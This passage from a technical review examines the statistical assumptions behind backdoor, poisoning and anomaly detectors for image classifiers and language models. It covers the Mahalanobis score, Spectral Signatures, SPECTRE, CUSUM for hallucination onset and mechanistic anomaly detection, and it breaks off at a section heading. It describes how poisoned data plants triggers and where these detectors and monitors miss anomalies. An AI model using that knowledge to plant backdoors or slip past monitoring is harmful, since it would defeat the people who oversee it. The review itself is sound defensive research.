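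The results also show that some unusual inputs are harmless. In the lower layers, the density score mostly tracked word frequency, with common words near the centre of the distribution and rare words at the edge. Sentences describing implausible events, such as a customer serving a waitress, did not stand out at any layer, although the score detected other kinds of error well. A detector using these activations would flag rare words more readily than implausible events.

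### Why the score works on image classifiers

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues published a version of the Mahalanobis score that became a standard way to detect images unlike a classifier's training data. It assumes that the features in each class are normally distributed with a covariance matrix common to all classes, and it measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues made this assumption because it gives the class probabilities the same mathematical form as a classifier's usual output layer. The score should then reflect how confidently an image can be assigned to a class.

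Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider the shared covariance implausible because the features of each class tend to spread from the origin in a different direction. They tested the explanation on a network trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They sorted 512 directions in the feature space by how much the training data varied along them and split them into two groups.

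| Directions used | Accuracy at naming the object | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.94 |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.94 |

Detection therefore depends on directions other than those that identify the object. The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each direction by the benign variance there, so a small deviation counts heavily where benign images hardly vary. Unfamiliar images vary more than familiar ones along these low-variance directions. A detector that used a single normal distribution for all classes also had an AUROC of 0.94.

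The score was thus effective although its derivation was wrong. It works when anomalies deviate along directions in which benign data vary little, whereas the derivation suggested that it should work wherever a classifier's confidence is informative. Anyone who uses the score elsewhere therefore has no guarantee that it will detect a new kind of anomaly.

Some of the published figures also rely on examples of anomalies. The full version of the method combines distances from several layers, using weights that it learns from unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for detecting photographs of scenes was 0.98 when it learned the weights from such photographs, but 0.43, worse than guessing, when it learned them from images of house numbers. With the same change, the AUROC of the version that ignores classes fell from 0.98 to 0.77.

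### Normal curves in alarm thresholds

Many detectors compute their score without assuming a normal distribution and use one only to set the threshold. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) cap unusually large activations in an image classifier and measure how much its confidence margin falls. A large fall suggests a backdoor trigger. They fit a distribution, such as a normal one, to the falls on a few clean images and raise an alarm when a new fall has a probability below 0.5% under that distribution. They warn that the actual false positive rate may differ from 0.5% because the clean set is small. A sample of 50 clean images will usually contain nothing from the top 0.5% of the distribution, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the distribution's assumed shape.

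Setting a threshold from a normal fit can fail when the score is bounded. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend an incoming image with many others and measure the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which is low when they all agree. Blending normally changes the prediction, but a trigger can force the same one every time, so the detector flags images with low entropy. They report missing fewer than 1% of triggered images at a preset false positive rate of 1%. Setting that rate requires knowing the lower tail of the entropy distribution on clean images, and entropy can't be negative. If clean entropies had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, a normal fit would put the 1% threshold at −0.16, and the detector would never flag anything. Using the 1st percentile of the observed clean entropies as the threshold would avoid this.

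Detectors that examine a whole model often use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median. For each label a classifier can output, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to any image. One abnormally small patch suggests a backdoor. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes the rule for "abnormally small" and uses a similar one. The rule divides each value's distance from the median by 1.4826 × MAD, because that product equals the standard deviation when the data are normal.

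A few outliers hardly affect the median or the MAD, which is why the rule is popular. But both describe the middle of the data, and using the constant 1.4826 to extrapolate from there to the tail assumes a normal distribution. For a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal one, a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false positive rate gives about 2%.

*Neural Cleanse* raises an alarm beyond 2 such units, which should correspond to 95% confidence. As Xiang and colleagues point out, that figure applies to a single value, but the detector examines one for each label. If the values were independent and normal, 21% of clean classifiers with 10 labels would have at least one abnormally small value by this standard, as would 63% of those with 43 labels.

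*UMD* tested its own detector, *Neural Cleanse* and a similar detector called PT-RED on ten clean classifiers for each of three image datasets. All three detectors had a nominal false positive rate of 5%, which should mean about one false alarm per 20 classifiers. The paper also tested two simplified variants of its detector on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) | Imagenette (10 classes) |
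|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 4 of 10 flagged | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| PT-RED | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| *UMD* | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| *UMD*, first variant | 10 of 10 | – | – |
| *UMD*, second variant | 6 of 10 | – | – |

With ten classifiers per cell, one or two false alarms are consistent with a true rate of 5%, but eight or ten are not. The false-alarm rate for *Neural Cleanse* on traffic signs is far below the 63% that normality predicts, which suggests that patch sizes there have a thinner lower tail than a normal distribution. Wrongly assuming normality can therefore make a detector raise too few alarms as well as too many.

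The first variant is the most informative because its threshold already corrects for the number of values. It searches all 90 ordered pairs of classes for a small change that turns one class into the other. Its threshold is the level that the largest of 90 independent normal values would exceed 5% of the time. Every clean classifier exceeded this threshold, and every one also exceeded the stricter threshold for a nominal FPR of 0.1%. At that rate, the second variant, which also checks whether a pair's trigger works on other pairs, flagged three of ten clean classifiers.

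Xiang and colleagues explain that some pairs of classes in clean models have naturally small triggers. The formula also uses the reciprocal of the trigger's size, which makes the tail of these values even longer. Both variants caught every backdoored classifier in the same experiment at the 5% setting, and Xiang and colleagues note that a much higher threshold might have separated the backdoored classifiers from the clean ones. A defender with no clean models for comparison would not know where to set that threshold.

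### A sequential test with the wrong likelihood

A wrong distribution can also spoil the score itself. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studies how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model produces between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. The classical method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total S that changes with every token:

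S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t))

Here x_t holds the measurements for token t. On average, faithful tokens lower S and hallucinated ones increase it, and the test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Unlike the detectors above, CUSUM also uses a model of harmful data. Itkin fitted both distributions to human-labelled text.

When both are correct, CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. No test can then have an average delay much below ln γ/D, where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D is the average log-likelihood ratio of a hallucinated token. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 from 33 measurements per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, this bound is ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

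| Detector | Average delay when it catches the hallucination |
|---|---|
| Theoretical floor | 1.3 tokens |
| CUSUM with a learned score | 11.5 tokens |
| Nonlinear classifier on single tokens | 17.9 tokens |
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 tokens |
| CUSUM with fitted normal distributions | About 41 tokens |

With the wrong distributions, the optimal procedure was slower than a plain linear classifier. It modelled the 33 measurements as independent and normally distributed, so it counted the evidence in correlated measurements several times. Itkin found that adding measurements made the procedure worse, because each one adds modelling error.

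The wrong likelihood explains only part of the gap between 1.3 and 41, because the learned score is also about nine times slower than the floor. These delays also make the learned detectors look faster than they are, because the averages leave out missed hallucinations. The learned CUSUM caught only 24% of hallucinations at this false alarm rate, and counting each miss as the longest possible delay raises the learned detectors' averages to between 56 and 66 tokens.

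The floor is an estimate from the same normal model. A method that assumes no particular distribution shape gave 1.6 tokens, which is the same order of magnitude. Both estimates treat successive tokens as independent, but Itkin expects the true floor to be higher because tokens are correlated.

Only 0.40 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token comes from a difference in means. The rest comes mainly from differences in spread, which a linear score cannot use. A CUSUM built on the change in covariance caught 6.5 percentage points more hallucinations than the best single-token classifier, though only on text from open-weight models.

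### Flagging unusual internal computation

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies these scores to a harder problem, noticing when a model has produced an answer by an unusual internal process even if the answer looks ordinary. EleutherAI tested it on "quirky" language models, training Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained an Alice-like name and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a Bob-like name. Each detector received only easy questions with Alice-like names as benign data. It then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

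The Mahalanobis distance on activations did best among the detectors that score each input separately, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Restricting it to the directions with the most variance lowered the average to 0.80, consistent with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that much of its ability to detect anomalies comes from the low-variance directions.

The AUROC was at least 0.988 on seven of the ten datasets, so the overall average implies a mean of about 0.6 or less on the other three, which cover science questions, sentiment and logical inference between sentences. The science questions violate the basic assumption that benign data stay the same, because the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector that learned what is normal from the easy questions could flag nearly every hard one as anomalous.

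EleutherAI also allowed some detectors to use statistics from the whole unlabelled test set, including the anomalies. The best of these finds directions in which the test data vary more than the benign data, and it had an average AUROC of 0.94. It does not have to treat all whitened directions alike, because the test set contains evidence about where the anomalies lie. This approach works best when many anomalies share one cause, as they do here, and it cannot detect the first anomaly in time to stop it.

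The same Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of around 0.8 on images altered to fool an ordinary classifier, but it did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such alterations. In a later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a large variety of activation features and scoring rules. Some combinations separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

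## What do filters for poisoned training data assume?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor without touching the model, by adding bad examples to the data that someone else will train it on. A common test uses CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of its ten labels. The attacker changes one pixel in some pictures of trucks, labels them "deer" and adds them to the training set. In *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), 250 such images were enough to make a classifier label 89% of altered trucks as deer. The classifier still got 92% of ordinary test images right, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

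A filter for poisoned data removes suspicious training examples so that the defender can train a new model on the rest. The defender may have no examples of the attack and no data known to be clean, so one large family of filters assumes latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form distinct clusters in the model's activations.

There are reasons to expect poisoned examples to look different from clean ones inside a trained network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that a network labels a real deer "deer" because of its deer features, but labels an altered truck "deer" because it finds truck features together with the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training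 should amplify the trigger's signal. Their filter worked on the later layers of a network but not on the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues' filter, Spectral Signatures, starts with a network trained on all the data, including the poisoned examples. For each label, it collects the activations of one layer, subtracts their mean and finds the direction v along which they vary most. It scores each image by the squared distance of its activations from the mean along v.

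The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that many from every label, starting with the highest scores. With a bound of 250 on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the filter removes 3,750 images. Even if it catches 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean, a false positive rate of 7%. That rate would be far too high for a detector that blocks users' requests, but losing that many clean training images usually does little harm.

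The score is useful only if v points roughly from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's examples, Δ the difference between the two means, and Σ_c and Σ_p the covariances of the clean and poisoned activations. The covariance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_c + εΣ_p + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none perpendicular to it. With 5% poison, this is only 4.75% of the squared distance between the means, so the means must be far apart before Δ stands out from the clean data's variation.

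The paper's main lemma assumes that neither class has a variance above s² in any direction. If s² is at most (ε/6)‖Δ‖², then some threshold on the distance along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. The lemma therefore applies only when the separation ‖Δ‖/s is at least √(6/ε), which is about 11 at 5% poisoning and 24.5 at 1%. The detector in the earlier worked example had a separation of 3.

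The proof first shows that v is close enough to Δ to keep at least two-thirds of the squared distance. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most s²/t² of any distribution with variance s² lies more than t from its mean. To reduce that share to 5%, t must be about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with about 2 for a normal distribution. The distances are large partly because the lemma assumes nothing about the shape of either class.

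| Poisoned share | Separation in the lemma | Separation in its finite-sample version | Enough if both classes are normal and equally spread in every direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.0 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |

Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them, but better constants would not remove the problem. Suppose both classes have variance s² in some direction unrelated to the trigger and hardly vary along Δ. Then v points towards Δ only if the separation exceeds 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 4.6 at 5% poisoning and 10 at 1%. Below that threshold, v points in the unrelated direction and the score contains no information about the poison.

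In the paper's experiments, the filter left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images in the training set, and between 0 and 57 when there were 250. The trigger then worked on the retrained networks about as rarely as on networks trained without poisoned data. For two of the attacks, the published statistics imply separations of only about 4 and 6 standard deviations, assuming 500 poisoned images among 5,500, but the lemma requires about 8. So the filter's success on those two attacks is an experimental finding that the lemma does not explain.

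Hayase and colleagues found that it does not carry over to every attack. Against their one-pixel trigger, the same filter eliminated the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned images. With 250, the backdoor still worked on 88% of altered truck images. With 125, the backdoor's success rate rose from 63% before filtering to 83% afterwards, because the filter had removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones in.

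### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, searches for the extra cluster directly. It groups the last hidden layer's activations by label, reduces their number of dimensions and runs k-means with k = 2. K-means places two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to the nearer centre. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

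K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs another test to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The defender can compare their sizes, since clean classes tended to split about evenly, while a class with 10% poison should produce a cluster with about 10% of the examples. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest treating scores above 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of poison. Both tests assume that the poison is the smaller cluster. A slower test is to retrain without the suspect cluster and see how the new network labels it. The new network should label altered trucks as trucks.

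Using two clusters assumes that the clean examples form one group and the poisoned ones another. Chen and colleagues report that the method also worked on classes made up of several natural subgroups. Less obviously, k-means tends to split data evenly. Suppose both groups are normal with standard deviation 1 in one direction and hardly vary along the line between their centres, so they should be easy to tell apart. Splitting all the data in half across the wide direction reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre by 2/π, or about 0.64. Separating the poisoned examples reduces it by ε(1 − ε)D², where ε is the fraction poisoned and D is the distance between the group centres. The correct split is better only if D exceeds about 3.7 at 5% poisoning or 8 at 1%. At smaller distances, k-means splits the clean data in two and scatters the poisoned examples across both halves.

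Clean data can also look clustered. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained backdoor samples. The scores overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with backdoors. The backdoors had arisen in ordinary training, not from poisoned data, but high scores on clean sets would cause false alarms whatever the attack. Such clusters may reflect natural features, which Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue are indistinguishable from planted triggers without further assumptions.

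### SPECTRE and robust whitening

Spectral Signatures fails when the poison differs from the clean data in a direction where the clean data vary little. Hayase and colleagues found that this is common in real activations, and they designed SPECTRE to correct for it.

Suppose clean activations have variance 100 in a noisy direction and 1 in a quiet one. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the data and have the same spread, but their mean is 10 units away in the quiet direction. That is ten standard deviations, so a detector that used the quiet direction would hardly ever make a mistake. Yet the poison raises the variance in that direction only from 1 to 5.75. Spectral Signatures therefore picks the noisy direction, where clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution.

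Whitening would solve this if the defender knew the clean covariance. The whitened mixture would have variance 1 in the noisy direction and 5.75 in the quiet one, so the quiet direction would stand out.

Ordinary whitening uses the covariance of the whole mixture, because that is all the defender can measure. It divides the noisy direction by √100 and the quiet one by √5.75, so both end up with variance 1. The poison is still ten clean standard deviations from the clean mean in the quiet direction, but it has also inflated the variance used to rescale that direction. After whitening, variance therefore can't show which direction contains the poison.

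SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, designed to recover the mean and covariance of the clean majority from contaminated data. Roughly, the estimator discards points that make the tails heavier than those of a normal distribution. Its guarantee therefore assumes that clean activations are normally distributed. After whitening with this estimate, SPECTRE scores each example, giving more weight to directions with excess variance. This is a compromise between using only the top direction, as Spectral Signatures does, and weighting all directions equally.

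Hayase and colleagues tested how much whitening matters by leaving it out or using ordinary whitening instead. The GAN attack in the last row uses a generative model to create poisoned images that match their labels.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
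| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| GAN | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Robust whitening helped most when little of the training data was poisoned. Ordinary whitening did almost as well as robust whitening against the GAN attack, so whether it fails depends on the attack.

These results are much better than the theory can explain. The estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of activations and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With the 4,096 activations in these experiments and 5% poison, that is nearly 7 billion examples, ignoring constants, and each label has about 5,000. SPECTRE first compresses the activations to k dimensions, but even k = 50 would require a million examples.

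Choosing k adds the further assumption that the poison is visible in the k directions with the most variance. The compression discards the direction that separates the poison if k is too small, and if k is too large it keeps directions in which clean data have heavy tails, which mislead the robust estimator. One attack needed a k of at most 55 and another needed at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore choose k automatically, picking the value that makes the suspected poison stand out most. Across all their attacks, this removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. With k fixed at 100, the average was 87% and the worst case was 4%.

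### The separation that SPECTRE still needs

Filters that use robust whitening still assume that clean and poisoned data are separated, though whitening changes how much separation they need. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for a simplified version of SPECTRE, assuming that clean and poisoned activations are both normal and that the poisoned ones vary less than the clean ones in every direction. After whitening, the distance between the means must be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ε is the initial poisoned share and ξ is a bound below 1 on the variance of the whitened poison. With enough examples, the filter then cuts the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε³, or a higher power of ε if the separation is larger.

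This requirement is weaker than the Spectral Signatures lemma's in two ways. It measures distance relative to the clean spread along Δ, whereas the lemma uses the largest spread in any direction. The required distance also grows more slowly as poison becomes rarer, rising by at most 24% when poisoning falls from 5% to 1%, compared with 124% in the lemma. But a defender can't use the theorem to check whether a given dataset qualifies, because its constants are unspecified and measuring the distance requires already knowing which examples are poisoned.

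A filter can miss some poisoned data if the model trains only once. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, about 64 images with a one-pixel trigger were too few to plant a working backdoor, so a filter only had to leave fewer than that. Missed poison matters more when training is continuous. Wang, Hayase and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many clients send updates to a shared model. With 3% malicious clients and 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten digits, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, including SPECTRE, because the few poisoned updates that got through each round added up.

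### Does the separation occur?

In 2018, Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Separation between poisoned and clean activations remained common in attacks studied up to 2022, but Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that attacks can avoid it. Even before then, it was not universal. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, leave the two kinds of activation poorly separated, which fits the failures on the one-pixel attack.

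Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, examined whether separation depends on the layer. They plotted activations from shallow, middle and deep layers for two kinds of trigger. When a simple patch trigger shifted every class to the next label, poisoned images stood apart in shallow and middle layers but merged with clean ones in deeper layers. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, they did not clearly separate at most layers. Such two-dimensional plots can hide or exaggerate clusters, but the detection results also varied greatly. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, activation clustering performed as follows:

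| Labels on the poisoned images | Attacks tested | Poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|
| One target label | 8 | 90% to 100% for six attacks, 0% for two |
| Each class shifted to the next label | 7 | Under 0.1% for all seven |
| Random labels | 7 | Under 1% for all seven |

Hou and colleagues argue that the failures occur because backdoors with many target labels are harder to learn, so the trigger no longer dominates the activations. But the experiment also changed the amount of poison per label. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. These make up about half of the examples with a given label if they all get that label, but only about a tenth if they are spread over ten labels. A lower share makes clustering harder even if the distance between the means stays the same, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

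In the single-label group, activation clustering missed two attacks entirely. One of them leaves labels unchanged and alters only images of the target class. That class has just 5,000 images, so the attack may have left no clean cluster to compare with.

FLARE takes the most abnormal value from every feature map (the grid of activations that one learned filter produces) across all layers, rather than choosing a single layer. It then clusters the whole dataset at once, without grouping by label. If the clean images split into clusters by class, it drops the last few layers, where class differences are strongest. It caught more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of the 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 81% in the other, with a false positive rate below 0.3%.

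FLARE still assumes that poisoned and clean images are separable, but in a combination of layers. It labels the more stable of two clusters (the one that holds together over a wider range of densities) as poisoned, which assumes that a shared trigger makes poisoned images more alike than clean ones. The results also depend on a stability threshold. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked on all five attacks that Hou and colleagues used to check the threshold, but at 0.05 the filter discarded 41% of clean images in one case and 34% in another. They acknowledge that separation may shrink when less of the data is poisoned than the 10% in their main tests.

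The broadest recent comparison, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable to the older filters. It reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. It also tested a selection of defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with five attacks and four network architectures. In these tests, Spectral Signatures often preserved accuracy on clean images but left the backdoor working.

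Some of that failure may come from violating the filter's assumption that poisoned images are a minority within their label. Abad and colleagues poisoned up to 20% of the whole dataset, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per label. If all the poisoned images get the same label, as is usual in such attacks, poisoning 1% of the dataset adds 500 images to that label, and poisoning 5% adds 2,500. At 5%, poisoned images outnumber clean ones five to one, so the mean lies close to the poisoned images, and the clean images get high scores and are removed first.

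## Does a proof of optimal backdoor detection cover the detector that is used?

Filters for poisoned data need the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. That person must instead check each input as it arrives. Xian and colleagues built a detector for this situation, but their theorem about the uniformly most powerful rule doesn't cover it, because the detector uses a different score on a different kind of model. Their separate guarantee on false alarms applies to the detector, within limits.

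### What the theorem assumes

Xian and colleagues derive their most powerful rule from three assumptions:

- A. Clean inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ.
- B. The attacker's model is a linear classifier, which gives an input x the target label whenever θᵀx > 0.
- C. The trigger adds a vector γ to the input. The defender knows the length of γ but not its direction.

Triggered inputs are then also normally distributed, with mean γ and covariance Σ. The most powerful test depends on the direction of γ, which the proof derives from the model. For given weights θ, the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label is Φ(γᵀθ/√(θᵀΣθ)). For γ of a fixed length, this share is largest when γ points in the same direction as θ. If the attacker used the most effective trigger, γ must point in that direction, so the defender can find it from the weights. The defender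 then knows both distributions, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the most powerful test.

The deduction fails if the attacker settles for a slightly worse trigger. Suppose clean inputs have variance 1 in every direction and γ has length 4. With the best trigger, 99.997% of triggered inputs get the target label, and the most powerful test catches 95% of them at a 1% false positive rate. With a trigger of the same length at 60 degrees to θ, 97.7% of triggered inputs still get the target label, but the same test catches only 37% of them.

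### From the theorem to the code

The theorem's score increases with the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances, one from the clean mean and one from the backdoored mean:

xᵀΣ⁻¹x − (x − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − γ) = 2γᵀΣ⁻¹x − γᵀΣ⁻¹γ

The quadratic terms cancel, as they did for linear probes, and the last term is a constant. The optimal score is therefore a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, with weights Σ⁻¹γ. If clean inputs vary equally in every direction, these weights are proportional to θ, so the best detector is the classifier's own score. The most suspicious inputs are then the ones the classifier most confidently gives the target label.

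The deployed detector runs the input through a deep network, takes the activations φ(x) near the last layer and computes

(φ(x) − μ)ᵀM⁻¹(φ(x) − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the clean activations and M is their covariance after shrinkage. The formula gives the squared distance from the clean mean, which corresponds to the first of the theorem's two distances. It leaves out the second, the only one that involves the trigger.

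The theorem shows that the difference between two Mahalanobis distances is optimal for known normal distributions, but Xian and colleagues describe their analysis as showing this for the Mahalanobis distance itself. To support the distance, they report that the theorem's linear score has different averages on clean and triggered data when the real trigger replaces γ. This is evidence for the linear score, which a defender without the trigger can't compute in this way. They also say, correctly, that the practical algorithm doesn't rely on assumptions A to C, but this means the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm is optimal.

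### What the change of score costs

ResNet18, the main image network in the paper, has 512 activations at the layer the detector uses. Suppose these activations are normally distributed, the defender knows their covariance exactly, and the trigger shifts them by 4 standard deviations in some direction. At a 1% false positive rate, the optimal linear rule has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations, so it catches about 95% of triggered inputs.

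The squared distance adds up the noise from all 512 directions. On clean inputs it has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 589. A shift of 4 raises the squared distance by only 16 on average, which is half a standard deviation.

| Shift in standard deviations | TPR of the optimal linear rule at 1% FPR | TPR of the distance at 1% FPR |
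|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 3.5% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 35% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 72% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

Catching 95% of triggered inputs with the distance requires a shift three times as large. The required shift grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of activations, so it would be about 19 for the 4,096 activations the paper uses from another network, VGG19.

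This results from not knowing the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. If that direction could be anything, no test with the same FPR could guarantee a higher TPR than the distance does for a shift of a given size. Under the normal model, the deployed score is therefore optimal in the worst case, which is a much weaker property than the one in the theorem.

A defender who doesn't know the target label might still avoid some of this loss. The last layer of a network has a separate set of weights for each label, and the theorem's argument suggests that the trigger pushes activations along the target label's weights. The defender could therefore run one linear test per label and divide the 1% false positive rate among them. With a shift of 4 in the predicted direction, this would catch about 82% of triggered inputs with ten labels and 69% with 43. Xian and colleagues did not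 try such a detector, and real triggers may not move activations in the predicted direction.

The calculation also leaves out shrinkage, which reduces the weight of directions with little clean variance. The deployed detector could therefore need a shift larger or smaller than 12, depending on the direction of the trigger's shift.

### How well the distance works on real triggers

The detector performs well, which suggests that many real triggers move the activations a long way. Xian and colleagues compared it with three other detectors, including STRIP, on ten attacks and two image datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

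| Attack | CIFAR-10, best rival | CIFAR-10, their detector | Traffic signs, best rival | Traffic signs, their detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| TrojanNN | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| SIG | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SSBA | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
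| TaCT | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

It was best or tied for best every time. The gains are largest where the rivals did little better than guessing, as on WaNet, which warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. (The traffic-sign values for the two adaptive attacks may be swapped. In the paper's tests with other amounts of shrinkage, Adaptive Patch scored at least 0.99 and Adaptive Blend 0.86 to 0.93.)

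The detector was weak against SIG and TaCT on traffic signs, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.71. If the scores were normal with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 would catch about 6% of triggered inputs at a 1% false positive rate. Less shrinkage helped against both attacks. As the weight on the simple matrix fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for SIG and from 0.67 to 0.77 for TaCT.

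The paper also tests attackers who train the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. On traffic signs, the detector's AUROC was 0.86 against one such attack and 0.82 against another that penalised the Mahalanobis distance directly. Both were higher than the AUROCs of the two rival detectors in that test.

Kou and colleagues show more clearly what a distance-based detector misses, because they measured the TPR at a 1% FPR. Their screen-operating agent has 2,048 activations when it chooses an action. A plain Mahalanobis detector caught 99.9% of the cases in which a patch in a fixed corner made the agent click a fixed spot. When the patch appeared at a random position and the agent clicked on the patch itself, the activations stayed closer to normal, and the same detector caught 53%, although its AUROC was still 0.989.

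*IDEA* caught 96% of those cases by also measuring how far the agent's internal state moves when it gets new instructions for the same screen. A triggered agent's state hardly moves, since the patch controls its action. On a larger model that was not used to design the method, *IDEA* caught 88% of such cases, while the plain distance caught 30%. But the plain distance did slightly better against a new full-screen trigger, at 99.8% compared with 97.5% for *IDEA*.

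### A likelihood ratio made from two classifiers

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) also uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to justify a backdoor detector. The detector relies on two altered copies of the suspect model. Training the first copy, called the backdoor expert, on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels leaves it unable to classify ordinary images but still responsive to the trigger. Training the second copy on clean images with correct labels weakens its backdoor. When the suspect model predicts a label, the detector divides the second copy's confidence in that label by the expert's confidence and raises an alarm if the ratio is low.

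Xie and colleagues argue that this is a likelihood ratio, and therefore the best possible score, if the expert is well calibrated on backdoored data and the other copy is well calibrated on clean data. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is too weak a condition to support the argument. If ten classes are equally common, a model that gives every label 10% confidence on every image is perfectly calibrated, but its output contains no information about the image.

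Even exact probabilities would not be enough, because a classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, whereas the lemma requires the probability of the image under each distribution. If an attacker relabels every triggered image as "dog", an expert with exact probabilities would be 100% confident in "dog" on all of them. Whenever the suspect model predicted "dog", the ratio would equal the clean copy's confidence that the image shows a dog. The detector would therefore flag images for which that confidence is low, whether or not they contain the trigger. This would happen even if the trigger were a yellow sticker that never appears in clean images.

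The detector still works well in experiments. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, it caught over 97% of triggered images at a false positive rate below 1%. This is good evidence for the method, but the lemma doesn't explain it.

### Setting the threshold from ranks

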